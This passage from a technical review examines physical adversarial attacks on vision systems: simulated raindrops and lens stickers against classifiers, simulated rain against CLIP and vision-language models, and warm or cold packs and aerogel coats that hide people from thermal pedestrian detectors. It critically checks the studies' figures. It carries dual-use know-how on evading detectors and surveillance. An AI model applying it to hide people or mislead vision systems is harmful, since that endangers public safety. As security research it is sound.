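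Liu and colleagues also used attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contributed most to the label. The drops changed these maps substantially even when a person could still see the whole object clearly. The researchers conclude that loss of image quality is probably not the main cause of the errors. The maps are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because almost anything that changes the label will also change the map.

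### Choosing positions with an attention map

*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) uses a program to choose the positions of simulated drops. The program first uses Grad-CAM to produce an attention map from the classifier's gradients, which requires white-box access, but the search that follows needs only the classifier's predictions.

The program draws a drop at random positions within the highlighted regions, one at a time, and keeps the position where the classifier labels the fewest images correctly. It then repeats the process to add more drops. The same pattern must work for all images of a class, because a sticker on a lens can't change between pictures.

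Within each drop, the program replaces a pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$I'(i,j)=\frac{\sum_{a,b} W(a,b)\,I(i+a,j+b)}{\sum_{a,b} W(a,b)}, \qquad W(a,b)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{a^2+b^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$I(i,j)$ is the original value of the pixel, and $a$ and $b$ are the distances to a neighbour across and down the picture. The weight $W$ shrinks with distance from the pixel, and $\sigma$ controls the width of the blur. The blur removes texture but leaves broad shapes. If $\sigma$ is three pixels, stripes that repeat every six pixels lose more than 99% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 30 pixels keep about 82%. The program also adds a fisheye distortion, forms each drop from a circle and an oval, and merges drops that overlap.

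The researchers tested VGG-19 on ImageNet pictures and ResNet34 on Caltech-101, which has 101 object classes. Both classifiers started at 100% accuracy. The third column of the table shows roughly how much of the 224 by 224 picture the drops cover, calculated as if they were separate circles.

| Number of drops | Radius in pixels | Picture covered | VGG-19 accuracy | ResNet34 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
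| 10 | 10 | 6% | 72% or 76% | 81% or 79% |
| 20 | 10 | 13% | 59% | 69% |
| 10 | 15 | 14% | 57% | 70% |
| 30 | 10 | 19% | 46% | 50% |
| 40 | 10 | 25% | 39% | 43% |
| 20 | 15 | 28% | 37% | 55% |

The first row has two values because the paper gives different results for the same setting in different places. Its summary also states that 20 drops lower accuracy by more than 45 points for VGG-19 and 40 for ResNet34. In the table, the losses are 41 and 31 points with a radius of 10 pixels, and 63 and 45 with a radius of 15. A single figure from this study is therefore incomplete without the radius.

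For VGG-19, the area the drops cover predicts accuracy well. Accuracy is 59% with 20 small drops and 57% with 10 large ones, which cover about the same area. Doubling the number of drops lowers it to 39% with 40 small drops and 37% with 20 large ones. ResNet34 fits the pattern less well, since 20 large drops reduce its accuracy less than 40 small ones. Still, much of the effect seems to come from how much of the picture the drops blur, which is more than a quarter with 20 large drops.

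Accuracy also varied a lot between classes. With 20 of the smaller drops, VGG-19 recognised 82% of parrots but only 22% of Walker hounds. Guesmi and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, many of which look alike. Mistaking one hound for another lowers accuracy as much as mistaking a dog for a vehicle. For a sign recogniser, the closest equivalent could be confusing two similar speed limits, which would be more serious than confusing two breeds, but AdvRain wasn't tested on signs.

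The researchers illustrate the value of choosing the drops' positions with three arrangements. Randomly placed drops lowered accuracy by 3 points, poorly chosen positions by 23, and the positions the program chose by 60. If this difference is typical, the search accounts for nearly all of the effect, whereas random light did much of the damage in several of the lighting attacks. But this is one example with a single random arrangement, and the 20-point gap between the first two shows how much the effect can vary between arrangements. A fair baseline would average over many random arrangements with the same number and size of drops.

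The weak effect of random drops is compatible with Liu and colleagues' videos, in which errors in a small share of frames could explain the results. Liu and colleagues didn't choose the positions of their real drops, and AdvRain, which searched for positions, used no real drops, so neither study shows what happens when an attacker puts real marks on a lens in positions picked by a search.

### Would a printed sticker behave like water?

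Guesmi and colleagues propose printing the chosen drops on a translucent sticker and attaching it to the lens. All their results come from software, although they describe the sticker in detail and some passages read as if they had used one. They acknowledge that the effect could depend on the camera, the sticker's position and the lighting.

A more basic reason to doubt that the results would carry over to stickers is that the simulation bends and blurs the scene within each drop, which ordinary ink does not do. Ink absorbs some of the light and tints the rest, which is why Li, Schmidt and Kolter modelled their dots as patches of colour. To imitate water, a sticker would need small bumps or frosted areas that redirect light.

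The simulated drops are also too small for a sticker directly on the lens. A drop with a radius of 10 pixels is about 9% as wide as the picture. With a two-millimetre aperture and a 60-degree view, the blurred mark would be that small only if the sticker were at least two centimetres in front of the aperture, as it could be on a windscreen or a protective cover. On the lens itself, each drop would blur into a broad haze, and the haze from 20 drops would overlap. The accuracy figures in the table don't measure whether enough of the effect would remain, so this would need a physical test.

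More recent research on marks in front of the lens does include physical tests. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a model that estimates distances from a single image. The attacker makes a small scratch on the lens or its cover, which causes bright lights, such as another car's headlights, to produce a streak in the picture. In software tests on driving scenes, the streak made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Physical tests with scratched acrylic and glass covers also produced distance errors well above the normal variation.

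He and colleagues note that a sticker marks every frame, while a scratch causes a streak only when a suitable light shines on it. Both require someone to reach the camera unobserved. Rain requires no such access, but nobody can control where the drops land.

### Simulated rain against vision-language models

In January 2026, Hu, Chen and colleagues used simulated rain to attack vision-language models in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*. They drew streaks of falling rain and changed the lighting of the scene. They call the streaks raindrops, but the streaks are in the air between the camera and the object, and the simulation doesn't include water on the lens.

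Six numbers control the rain: its brightness, density and direction, the length and width of the streaks, and their blur. The program overlays streaks of several sizes. It then multiplies the picture's brightness by

$$G = w_{\ell}L + (1-w_{\ell})$$

where $L$ is a map of soft-edged patches of light and $w_{\ell}$, set to 0.5, controls their strength. At a point where $L$ is 0.4, for example, $G$ is 0.7 and the picture loses 30% of its brightness.

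The search runs on CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with labels, and has two stages. In the first, the program keeps the layer of rain fixed and adjusts only how strongly it shows, to reduce the correct label's lead over the closest wrong one, with a penalty for changing the picture too much. In the second, it varies the rain and the lighting together until a wrong label wins by a set margin. It does this using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones.

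Hu and colleagues used the same 300 photographs as the studies of relighting and coloured triangles. The table gives the accuracy of four CLIP models, followed by how many percentage points they lost when the program left out the lighting or the rain.

| CLIP model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under full attack | Points lost, rain and lighting | Points lost, rain only | Points lost, lighting only |
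|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 35% | 62 | 36 | 12 |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 42% | 56 | 45 | 17 |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 58% | 40 | 31 | 13 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 54% | 39 | 27 | 20 |

The streaks did more damage than the lighting on every model. The full attack was stronger than the optimised relighting from *When Lighting Deceives* on three of the four models, but three points weaker on OpenAI CLIP. MSLA's triangle of coloured light covered no more than about 5% of a picture but left all four models with lower accuracy than the rain did, so rain across a whole photograph is not necessarily more harmful than a small patch in the right place.

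The researchers then gave the same rainy pictures to six VLMs without a further search. Caption scores fell by 22 to 34 points, and question-answering accuracy fell by 27 to 33 points. LLaVA-1.5 went from 68% correct to 38%, and OpenFlamingo from 45% to 14%. These are the same small, older open models as in the MSLA tests.

Hu and colleagues added all the rain in software and never tested the attack physically. They also report no comparison with random rain of the same strength, and the models might have lost much of their accuracy in any simulated rain that heavy. In the first stage, the rain layer can make up as much as 70% of the picture, and only the penalties keep it below that limit.

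This attack also seems impractical outdoors, because the attacker would have to control the density and angle of the rain for each photograph. The study makes more sense as a search for weather that a model handles badly. The next step would then be to photograph the same scenes in real showers and check whether the models fail in the conditions identified by the simulation.

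## Hot and cold blocks worn against thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the radiation that surfaces emit, so a projector or laser pointer has little effect on it. To hide a person from the camera, researchers change the pattern of heat on the body, often with small adhesive packs that warm or cool the clothing over them.

The packs that researchers call "infrared blocks" work by temperature. A warm pack emits more infrared radiation than the clothing around it, and a cool pack emits less. Neither needs an outside light source, unlike a road sign, which reflects the light of a near-infrared lamp.

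### How much more a warm surface emits

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of a surface radiates:

$$M = \varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

Here $T$ is the absolute temperature in kelvin and $\sigma$ is a constant. The emissivity $\varepsilon$ is the share of the theoretical maximum that the material emits. The packs in the experiments below reach about 53 °C or 24 °C. Suppose the outer surface of the clothing is at 30 °C, or 303 kelvin, and has the same emissivity as the packs. Compared with the clothing, the packs then emit

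$$\left(\frac{326}{303}\right)^4 \approx 1.34 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{297}{303}\right)^4 \approx 0.92$$

times as much. The law covers all wavelengths. At 10,000 nanometres, within the range that thermal cameras record, the contrast is a little greater, with ratios of 1.40 and 0.91. Even an 8% difference can show up as a dark patch, because thermal cameras usually spread the temperatures in a scene across the whole grey scale.

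Cloth over a pack reduces the contrast because the camera mainly records the temperature of the outermost surface. If the shirt above the warm pack reaches 40 °C, the ratio falls from 1.34 to 1.14. If the shirt above the cool pack is at 27 °C, the ratio rises from 0.92 to 0.96, which halves the contrast.

An attacker could also use a material with a low emissivity, such as aluminium. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (*Infrared Invisible Clothing*, 2022) chose to control temperature instead because radiation is more sensitive to it. A 1% change in absolute temperature changes emission by about 4%, while a 1% change in emissivity changes it by only 1%. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because emissivity can vary much more than temperature. Bare aluminium can emit less than a tenth as much as cloth at the same temperature, whereas even a 1% change in absolute temperature is about 3°C. But aluminium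 also reflects radiation from its surroundings, so its appearance to a thermal camera depends on where the wearer stands. It also has to be the outermost layer, where people can see it.

### From light bulbs to adhesive packs

The earliest physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector used a board of small light bulbs that a person held in front of the body. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, found that each bulb appears in the thermal image as a soft round spot, so their program only had to choose the centres of 22 spots. In physical tests, the board lowered the average precision (AP) of the YOLOv3 detector by 34.48%. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 14.91%, so covering part of the body produced over two-fifths of the effect.

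A board works from only one side. Zhu, Hu and colleagues designed clothing with a black-and-white pattern that looks like a QR code, and stuck pieces of aerogel, a very good insulator, on the black areas. The aerogel keeps body heat in, so the surface above it stays cooler. The pattern repeats across the cloth, and they optimised it over random crops and folds so that any part a camera sees should work.

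The clothing lowered YOLOv3's AP by 64.6%, compared with 28.3% for a random pattern and 22.8% for fully insulated clothing. Arranging the warm and cool areas well was more effective than blocking more heat. A fully insulated person may still have a recognisable outline, with a warm head and hands.

*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the insulation with warming and cooling packs. Passers-by can't see the packs under clothing, though someone watching the thermal image might. Each pack appears as a patch with no texture, so the program selects only shapes and positions. It divides each patch into a grid of nine cells, each of which can be on or off, and searches using particle swarm optimisation with a penalty for larger patches.

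In software tests on the detector YOLOv5, four patches placed by Wei and colleagues' method, with sides 12% as long as the person's height, had an attack success rate of 40.4%. Randomly placed patches that didn't overlap reached 23.9%. The method did better only with smaller or fewer patches, although Wei and colleagues conclude that it comprehensively outperforms random placement. With five patches of 16%, both methods reached 77.8%. With seven patches of 14%, random placement did slightly better, at 73.0% against 71.0%. Once the patches cover enough of the body, their exact positions seem to matter little.

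In tests with real packs at up to four metres, the attack success rate was over 90% at one and two metres but fell to about 34% farther away. The camera's resolution was only 160 by 120 pixels, so the shapes blurred quickly with distance. Wei and colleagues also say the attack works poorly from other angles, because the packs go out of view when the wearer turns. They report that wearing another garment over the packs hardly changes the thermal image. This is plausible for thin cloth pressed against a pack, but they support it with example images instead of temperature measurements.

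### Seven blocks in software

In AdvIB (adversarial infrared blocks), Hu and colleagues replaced the nine-cell grids with rectangles that can lie at any angle. Each block's four parameters are its position, grey value, length and angle. The grey value is 0.9 for a warm block and 0.1 for a cool one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The length is a percentage of the width of the person's bounding box. A warm block's width is 74% of its length and a cool block's is 45%, to match the shape of real packs.

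The main tests used seven blocks with a length of 12%. They would cover only about 2 to 3% of a box two and a half times as tall as it is wide.

The pictures came from a public dataset of streets and highways released by FLIR, which makes thermal cameras. Hu and colleagues kept 1,011 pictures with people more than 120 pixels tall. They trained YOLOv3 on 710 of them and tested it on the other 301. Without an attack, its AP was 90.7%. They then used differential evolution to find a separate arrangement of blocks for each picture, which took an average of 473 trial images.

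| Seven blocks, length 12% | ASR | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Optimised | 49.2% | 39.8% |

The search raised the ASR by less than five points but lowered AP by almost 18 points. AP also depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, so the search may have lowered the rank of many people's boxes without making the detector miss those people.

The small difference in ASR between the search and the random baseline is puzzling, because the search begins with 100 random arrangements per picture. If each arrangement independently had a 44.6% chance of hiding a person, almost nobody would remain visible after 100 attempts. So either the random baseline also had many attempts, or success depends mostly on the person and the scene. Hu and colleagues do not state how many random arrangements they allowed in the baseline.

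Block size made much more difference than the search. As block length increased from 6% to 16%, the ASR rose from 18.2% to 68.5% with seven optimised blocks and from 15.5% to 64.8% with random blocks.

The contrast between the blocks and the body also affected the attack success rate. In a separate test, the rate was 73.89% for blocks with a grey value of 0.1 and 28.09% for blocks at 0.7, which is close to the grey of the people in the pictures. The main test reached only 49.2%, even though its search could also use the darkest blocks, and the reason for this difference is unclear.

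### Real blocks from 28 positions

For the physical tests, Hu and colleagues attached packs inside the front, side and back of the wearer's clothing. They photographed the wearer from four distances and seven angles, with 0° as the front and 180° as the back. The table gives the ASR in percent, with AP in brackets.

| Angle | 3.8 m | 5.4 m | 7.0 m | 8.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 (58.7) | 80.6 (71.2) | 91.2 (77.2) | 100 (53.4) |
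| 30° | 100 (35.3) | 100 (75.0) | 72.7 (51.9) | 100 (32.3) |
| 60° | 100 (23.3) | 45.8 (52.4) | 77.8 (49.0) | 70.7 (48.8) |
| 90° | 100 (52.5) | 81.3 (34.0) | 100 (62.5) | 53.4 (90.5) |
| 120° | 100 (51.5) | 40.8 (54.1) | 92.1 (85.7) | 86.4 (100) |
| 150° | 100 (44.6) | 97.9 (64.4) | 100 (38.3) | 48.9 (76.6) |
| 180° | 100 (65.9) | 100 (41.9) | 100 (19.2) | 91.2 (73.6) |

The attack success rate was at least 80% in 21 of the 28 positions, and the lowest was 40.8%, at 5.4 metres and 120°. Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to distance, which makes the blocks smaller in the picture. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since the average was 78% at 5.4 metres but 91% at 7.0 metres. The attack was weakest on average at 60°, with a 74% success rate, possibly because the camera sees the blocks on both the front and the side at a slant from that angle.

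Across all 28 positions the average was 87%, far above the 49.2% in software, although most attacks get weaker in physical tests. The researchers may have found blocks that suited their particular wearers and surroundings, whereas the street pictures used in software show many different people. The packs can hide a person, but the researchers report no physical test with randomly placed blocks, so it is unclear how much the choice of placement contributes.

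At 8.6 metres and 120°, the ASR is 86.4% but AP is 100%. An ASR of 86.4% means the detector missed most of the people, while an AP of 100% means it gave every person a box and ranked no false box above those. Both could be correct if the ASR counts only boxes above a fixed confidence, while AP also includes boxes with very low confidence. A misprint is also possible, but swapping the two numbers wouldn't remove the contradiction, and a similar one appears at 3.8 metres, where the ASR is 100% at every angle and AP is never below 23.3%.

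If low confidence is the explanation, the detector still picked up some sign of these people. An operator could recover many of them by lowering the confidence threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms.

### One cold pattern for every wearer

AdvIB's software search finds a new arrangement for each picture, but people can't rearrange the packs under their clothes as they walk past a camera. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, looked for one pattern that would work for everybody. Their method, UPPA (universal physical patch attack), uses only cold patches and solves

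$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \phi\big(\Gamma_\ell(X_i(\theta))\big)$$

where $X_i(\theta)$ is picture $i$ with the pattern $\theta$ on the person, and $\phi$ is the detector's confidence that the person is there. Averaging over $L$ random changes $\Gamma_\ell$, which include folds in the cloth, is expectation over transformation again. The program also averages over $N$ pictures, so a pattern that hides one person very well gains little if it fails on the rest.

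The pattern is a six-by-six grid of cells, each present or absent, with curved edges. A single control point bends each edge:

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2P_0 + 2t(1-t)P_1 + t^2P_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

$P_0$ and $P_2$ are the fixed ends of the edge. $P_1$ can move at right angles to the edge by up to 45% of the cell spacing, a limit that keeps neighbouring edges from colliding. The midpoint of the edge moves half as far as $P_1$, so the edge bulges by at most 22.5% of the spacing. The smooth outline suits cold patches because heat spreads through cloth and blurs fine detail.

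In software, particle swarm optimisation reached an attack success rate of 62.42% against YOLOv3, compared with 55.41% for random search. Random search is a better baseline than a single random pattern, but it doesn't show how well an arbitrary cold pattern would work.

The curves may matter less than the researchers suggest. Cells with straight edges reached an ASR of 52.23%, about ten points below cells with curved edges. But when Hu and colleagues gave each curved edge two control points, the ASR fell to 40.56%. These curves can draw nearly every shape that the simpler ones can, so their best pattern should be about as good, and the search probably failed to find it in its ten rounds. Some of the ten-point advantage over straight edges may also come from how easily the search handles each kind of shape.

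UPPA's main contribution is a pattern that transfers to new pictures. The researchers optimised it for YOLOv3 on one FLIR dataset, then used it unchanged on four others. The table compares it with patterns made specifically for each dataset.

| Dataset | ASR, pattern made for this dataset | ASR, pattern reused from the first FLIR dataset |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR v2 | 47.27% | 43.64% |
| LLVIP | 45.45% | 41.41% |
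| MFNet | 86.21% | 77.01% |
| M3FD | 35.66% | 34.27% |

Reusing the pattern weakened the attack by only one to nine points, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on details of the first dataset. The differences between rows are much larger, so how well the attack works depends more on the pictures than on where the pattern came from. The reported average transfer rate of 51.75% includes the dataset on which the researchers made the pattern. Without that dataset, the average is 49.1%.

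It is harder to judge how well the attack transfers to other detectors. The pattern made for YOLOv3 hid 60.20% of people from another detector, Faster R-CNN, but this seems to count only people it had already hidden from YOLOv3. The percentages fit that reading, since the YOLOv3 rate of 62.42% is 98 out of 157 people, and 60.20% is 59 out of those 98. The pattern could therefore have hidden as few as 38% of all 157 people from Faster R-CNN.

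In the physical test against YOLOv3, the ASR was 100% from 4.8 to 6.0 metres, then fell gradually to 85.29% at 8.4 metres. The researchers give an overall rate of 92.59% and don't explain why it is lower than the 95.1% average of the seven distances. Both figures are high for a pattern that nobody adjusted to the wearer. The results cover only distance, so there is less evidence for UPPA than for AdvIB that the attack still works when the wearer turns. The researchers display the patches inside a transparent raincoat and say that ordinary clothing could hide them. Thicker clothing would weaken the contrast, but they report no comparison.

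### A coat designed on a three-dimensional body

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a body that turns and bends. The team again used aerogel, an insulator that needs no heating or cooling. Their earlier QR-code clothing had visible insulation on the outside and took seven people 15 days to make. The new coat has 36 squares of aerogel on the inside, each six centimetres wide.

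The researchers built three-dimensional computer models of a person and a coat and covered them with real thermal photographs. They photographed the clothing by day and by night, indoors and outdoors, because its temperature pattern changes with these conditions. Each of the 36 squares has two coordinates and an angle, which gives 108 numbers to optimise. The program draws the dressed figure from a random direction, pastes it into a street scene and runs the detector, YOLOv9. It then calculates how moving or turning each square would change the detector's confidence. This calculation requires white-box access to the detector, whereas HOTCOLD Block, AdvIB and UPPA need only its outputs.

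For the main physical test, volunteers turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from the camera. The team extracted 6,000 images from 100 videos.

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| 36 squares at random | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| 36 squares in optimised positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

With the same number of squares, the optimised coat hid people about three times as often as the random one. This is the strongest evidence in the thermal studies that their arrangement matters with real materials. The percentages include people whom YOLOv9 would have missed in ordinary clothes. Without them, the success rates would be roughly 79% indoors and 75% outdoors. The researchers also ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.7, while the UPPA team used a limit of 0.5. A higher limit makes an attack look more successful, so the two studies' rates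 aren't directly comparable.

At five metres, the coat's success rate was above 77% at all 11 angles the researchers tested around the body. It was lowest from the side, where there are fewer squares. With the wearer facing the camera, the rate stayed above 78% from three to eight metres and dropped quickly beyond that.

Zhu and colleagues also tested different postures:

| Arms | Standing | Sitting |
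|---|---|---|
| Hanging | 81.06% | 77.51% |
| Lifted | 76.85% | 75.30% |
| Spread | 73.22% | 71.98% |
| Crossed | 60.79% | 56.19% |

Crossed arms cover the squares on the chest and lower the success rate by 20 to 21 points. A bag or a child carried in front would probably have a similar effect. Sitting matters less, even though the computer model was always standing. The volunteers held these postures or turned on the spot, so the tests capture little of how someone moves when walking past.

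The hidden squares probably show up because the aerogel keeps body heat from reaching the outside of the coat, and the camera records the cooler surface. The researchers instead say that infrared imaging can penetrate clothing, but ordinary cloth lets through little thermal radiation.

### Which detectors resist

The next table compares the ASR in software for five detectors that appear in all three studies of hot and cold packs. The studies used blocks of different sizes and counted success differently, so each column is mainly useful for ranking detectors under one attack.

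| Detector | HOTCOLD Block | AdvIB | UPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 40.1% | 49.2% | 62.42% |
| Faster R-CNN | 49.4% | 45.1% | 89.91% |
| Mask R-CNN | 36.3% | 43.4% | 85.05% |
| RetinaNet | 22.6% | 78.8% | 44.30% |
| DETR | 4.5% | 32.1% | 20.20% |

RetinaNet was the easiest to fool with AdvIB but the second hardest with the other two attacks, so a detector that resists one kind of block may not resist another. DETR was the most resistant to all three attacks. It uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of a picture to every other part, and all three teams suggest that this helps.

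However, the 3D-modelling study shows that an attacker can overcome much of this resistance. In software, a coat pattern made for YOLOv9 alone fooled DETR in 29.75% of cases. Optimising the pattern against three detectors at once, including DETR's relative Deformable DETR, raised the rate to 81.03%, the highest among nine detectors not used in the search. DETR may therefore have done well in the earlier studies partly because their searches weren't suited to it. With real clothing, optimising against three detectors raised the attack's success rate from 18.55% to 57.29% on DINO, another transformer-based detector, and from 41.91% to 62.55% on YOLOv11.

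The AdvIB study also overstates its lead over HOTCOLD Block. It reports that AdvIB lowered the average AP of six detectors by 52.1 points, against 44.9 for HOTCOLD Block. But 52.1 is the gap between the average AP under attack, 47.9%, and 100%. Without an attack, the detectors averaged about 90.5%, so the drop was 42.6 points, slightly less than HOTCOLD Block's. AdvIB had a higher average ASR, 49.9% against 32.2%, although the two groups of six detectors weren't identical.

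### Cold days, hot days and long shifts

A pack's contrast depends on the temperature of the clothing around it, which varies with the weather. This table shows the calculation from the start of the section repeated for other clothing temperatures.

| Outer surface of the clothing | Emission of a 53 °C pack | Emission of a 24 °C pack |
|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 1.64 times the clothing's | 1.13 times the clothing's |
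| 24 °C | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| 30 °C | 1.34 | 0.92 |
| 35 °C | 1.25 | 0.86 |

On a cool day, the outside of a coat may be at 15 °C, so a "cold" pack that stays at 24 °C would be warmer than the coat and appear as a pale patch. If the clothing were also at 24 °C, the pack would not show up. This matters most for UPPA, which has no warm patches. If its patches appeared pale, the attack might still work fairly well, since white patterns reached 51.59% in software. With no contrast, the image would show a person in ordinary clothes.

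Insulation, however, works less well in hot weather. It lets the surface of the coat cool toward the temperature of the air, so the contrast is strongest on a cold day. Zhu and colleagues explain that above about 30 °C the aerogel squares are almost as warm as the body, and the pattern fades. A cold pack would stand out more in that heat until it warmed up.

The coat's success rate was 78.08% in sunny weather, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog. The small differences are unsurprising, because there is little fog between the camera and the wearer at a few metres. The researchers report no separate results for rain, snow or strong wind, all of which can change the temperature of a coat's surface. Most of the software results use street pictures taken in Santa Barbara, California, between November and May, so they are also poor evidence about hard frost or summer heat. UPPA had its lowest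 success rate against YOLOv3 on M3FD, a dataset with more varied weather.

The packs also work for only a limited time. In the HOTCOLD Block and AdvIB studies, the warming packs stayed at an average of 53 °C for six hours and the cooling packs reached 24 °C for four. The patches in the UPPA study stayed at about 24 °C for up to ten hours. None of the three teams reports how the success rate changed over that time. Because the cooling packs run out before the warming packs, someone wearing both would have only part of the pattern after four hours.

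The aerogel coat has no such limit. Its success rate fell only from 83.17% to 77.83% over five hours, which is long enough to pass many cameras if the day stays cool and the wearer keeps their arms away from their chest.

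## What makes the attacks hard to notice

Hu and colleagues call AdvIB stealthy because people can't see the warm and cold packs under a coat, but the packs show clearly in the thermal image. Researchers also use "stealthy" for attacks that anyone at the scene can see. Asking what is hard to notice, and for whom, helps in judging these claims.

### Three meanings of "stealthy"

"Stealthy" can mean that people cannot see the disturbance, as with near-infrared light, packs under clothing and lamps that flicker too fast to notice. This claim has a sound physical basis, and Wang and colleagues' test of infrared vision on 200 people mostly supports it. However, a passer-by might still notice the equipment. Zimmer and colleagues put their lamp and printed film two metres from the sign, and Guo and colleagues lit one sign with 30 LED units.

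Other researchers call an attack hard to notice when people see the disturbance but take it for something ordinary, such as a raindrop, a shadow or a lamp. Guesmi and colleagues, for example, say that AdvRain's simulated drops would go unnoticed because people associate them with natural rain. Whether a disturbance looks ordinary depends on the setting. Drops on a lens look odd after a dry week, and a triangle of shade on a sign looks normal only if something nearby could have cast it.

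A third sense of "hard to notice" is that the disturbance is brief. Huang and Ling note that an attacker can switch a projection on and off or change its pattern. Lovisotto and colleagues add that an attacker could compute several projections in advance and swap between them as the ambient light changes. In their road test, the car took about three to four seconds to travel from 18 metres to 7 metres from the sign, so an attacker might need to light the sign for only a few seconds per car. This hides the pattern from people who arrive later, but not from the driver, who is approaching the sign while it is lit.

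### Who might notice

The table compares what four kinds of observer could see. The entries follow from how each attack works, not from tests with people.

| Attack | Passer-by | Driver | Person watching the camera feed | Investigator with recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared pattern on a sign | Normal sign, and the lamp | Normal sign | Red or purple pattern | The same pattern in many frames |
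| Fast-flickering lamp | Steadily lit sign, and the lamp | Steadily lit sign | Stripes | Stripes that may drift between frames |
| Packs under clothing | Ordinary clothes | Ordinary clothes | Pale or dark patches in the thermal image | Patches that stay in place on the body |
| Drops or a sticker on the lens | Nothing, without looking at the lens | Nothing, without looking at the lens | Blurred spots | Spots that never move or dry |
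| Shadow of a card | Shadow, and the card | Shadow | Shadow | Shadow to compare with the sun's position |
| Projector or visible laser on a sign | Bright pattern, and perhaps the equipment | Bright pattern | Bright pattern | Pattern that starts and stops as a car passes |

Infrared light, fast flicker and hidden packs are easier to see in the camera feed than at the scene, but this protects a system only if someone watches the feed. A driver normally watches the road, so the pattern may be discovered only after an accident, and only if the car saved its images. A log of recognised signs would contain the wrong label but not its cause.

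Hu and colleagues support their claim that AdvIB is stealthy with photographs and a count of its packs, but they did not test whether people notice it. They argue that it is stealthier than HOTCOLD Block because it uses seven packs instead of 12. This matters more to someone watching the thermal image, where both sets are visible. It makes little difference to a passer-by unless the packs cause a bulge, because a coat hides both sets.

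### Structural similarity

Some researchers measure stealth with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004. It compares the clean and altered pictures in small windows. For a window $a$ in the clean picture and the matching window $b$ in the altered one,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

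Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average brightness of the two windows, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations, which measure how much the brightness varies within each. The covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ measures how closely the two patterns of light and dark match. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The SSIM of the whole picture is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

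Suppose a drop blurs a window so that the average brightness and the pattern stay the same, but the standard deviation falls from 20 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The covariance is then 80. With the usual value of 58.5 for $C_2$, the window's score is

$$\frac{2 \times 80+58.5}{400+16+58.5}\approx 0.46$$

Guesmi and colleagues report that AdvRain's SSIM falls from 0.89 with 10 drops to 0.69 with 40. They conclude that people would find the drops difficult to detect, but they relied on SSIM and their own judgement and did not test this with participants.

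SSIM is a poor substitute for asking people what they notice, partly because it averages over the whole picture. In Huang and Ling's comparison of projector attacks, the older method, which projects one coloured square, had an SSIM of 0.973 to 0.976, depending on the classifier. SPAA's faintest patterns had only 0.934 to 0.940. By this measure the square is harder to notice, but Huang and Ling describe it as clearly visible and less stealthy. The square covered about 2.6% of the projection. If it took up a similar share of the photograph, the average would stay near 0.97 even if every window inside the square scored zero.

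SSIM also doesn't measure whether a change fits its context. The same drops on the same photograph get the same score whether the day was wet or dry. A tree's shadow and a sharp triangle of shade can have almost the same score if they darken similar areas by the same amount, although the triangle may look much stranger. Guesmi and colleagues compare their attack's success rate with that of an earlier attack, FakeWeather, at the same SSIM, but they also call FakeWeather's patterns unrealistic and pixelated. If they are right, two pictures with the same score can differ a lot in how suspicious they look.

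SSIM also compares the camera's images, which passers-by never see. A near-infrared pattern could therefore lower SSIM a great deal while the sign still looked normal to them.

### More drops, more errors

SSIM can still measure how much a picture changes as one attack gets stronger. Guesmi and colleagues varied the number of raindrops and measured both SSIM and accuracy. They don't state the drop size for the SSIM values, but the radius was probably 10 pixels, the only size for which they report accuracy with 30 and 40 drops.

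| Number of drops | SSIM | VGG-19 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 72% |
| 20 | 0.78 | 59% |
| 30 | 0.73 | 46% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 39% |

Increasing the number of drops from 10 to 40 reduced the classifier's accuracy by another 33 percentage points, but it also lowered SSIM, a measure of image similarity, by 0.20. When Guesmi and colleagues discuss stealth, they highlight the SSIM of 0.89 for 10 drops. In their summary, they instead highlight the loss of accuracy with 20 drops, for which SSIM is 0.78. The attack did not achieve the higher similarity and the larger loss of accuracy at the same time.

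SPAA's projections involve the same trade-off. Against the classifier Inception v3, their SSIM falls from 0.937 at the weakest setting to 0.843 at the strongest.

### Tests with people

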